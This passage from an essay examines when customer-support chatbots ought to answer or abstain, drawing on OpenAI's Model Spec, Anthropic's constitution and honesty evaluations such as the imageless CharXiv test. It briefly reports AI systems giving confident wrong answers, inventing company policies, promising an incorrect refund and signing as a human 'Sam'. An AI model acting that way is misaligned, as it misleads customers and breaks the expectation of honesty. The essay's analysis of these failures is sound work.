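If every error cost 812 Canadian dollars, as Moffatt's did, and an employee's time cost 8, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. If the average error cost 40 dollars, the threshold would be 80%. The threshold could therefore differ between questions in the same conversation, such as one about opening hours and one about refunds. The calculation also assumes that the assistant can estimate p, but Wagner's results cast doubt on whether it can do so for unanswerable questions.

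### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A chatbot would break this rule by inventing a login policy or by falsely stating that it had forwarded a complaint to an engineer.

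The Spec's first value, faithfulness to human intent, also suggests that a chatbot shouldn't invent policies. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A support question that the company's documents don't cover is one such situation. The company may have told the assistant only to be helpful, but it presumably wants customers to hear its real policies.

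The Spec's first version, from May 2024, ranked replies to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Accuracy alone would score the last three the same. The reply from "Sam" was a confident wrong answer, the worst outcome in this ranking. The ranking also counts against a model that abstains too often, because it places no answer below a hedged right answer.

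In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new version also tells models to ask for clarification when they need it and to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question where they can. But he objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would be a customer who insists on an explanation when the documents contain only a partly relevant rule.

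Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and express no more or less confidence than it has. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it helps with, but it should still tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. Companies also may not have Claude deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, which would cover an email signed "Sam" if the customer took the sender for a person. The constitution also counts unhelpfulness as a drawback, so a model that abstained whenever it had the slightest doubt would not meet its standard.

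According to Mowshowitz, the Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Their guidance is much the same for a model that lacks an answer. The model should make the gap clear and still be as useful as it can.

### What developers measure

These documents describe intended behaviour, and actual behaviour can fall short of it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, including tests of honesty and factuality.

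When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test of how models respond when the information they need is missing. The researchers removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and asked the questions anyway. OpenAI's older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

That is a large improvement, but on an easy version of the problem, like the empty lists of passages in MTRAG. The Cursor assistant may have faced a harder version, with documents about logins, sessions and devices that did not explain the logouts. A test closer to that situation would keep the chart and ask for a value it does not show.

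The Air Canada error needs a different test. A developer could give a model a policy page and an older document that contradicts it, then ask a question that both appear to answer. A model that only checks whether some document supports its reply could pass every test with missing information and still promise a customer the wrong refund.
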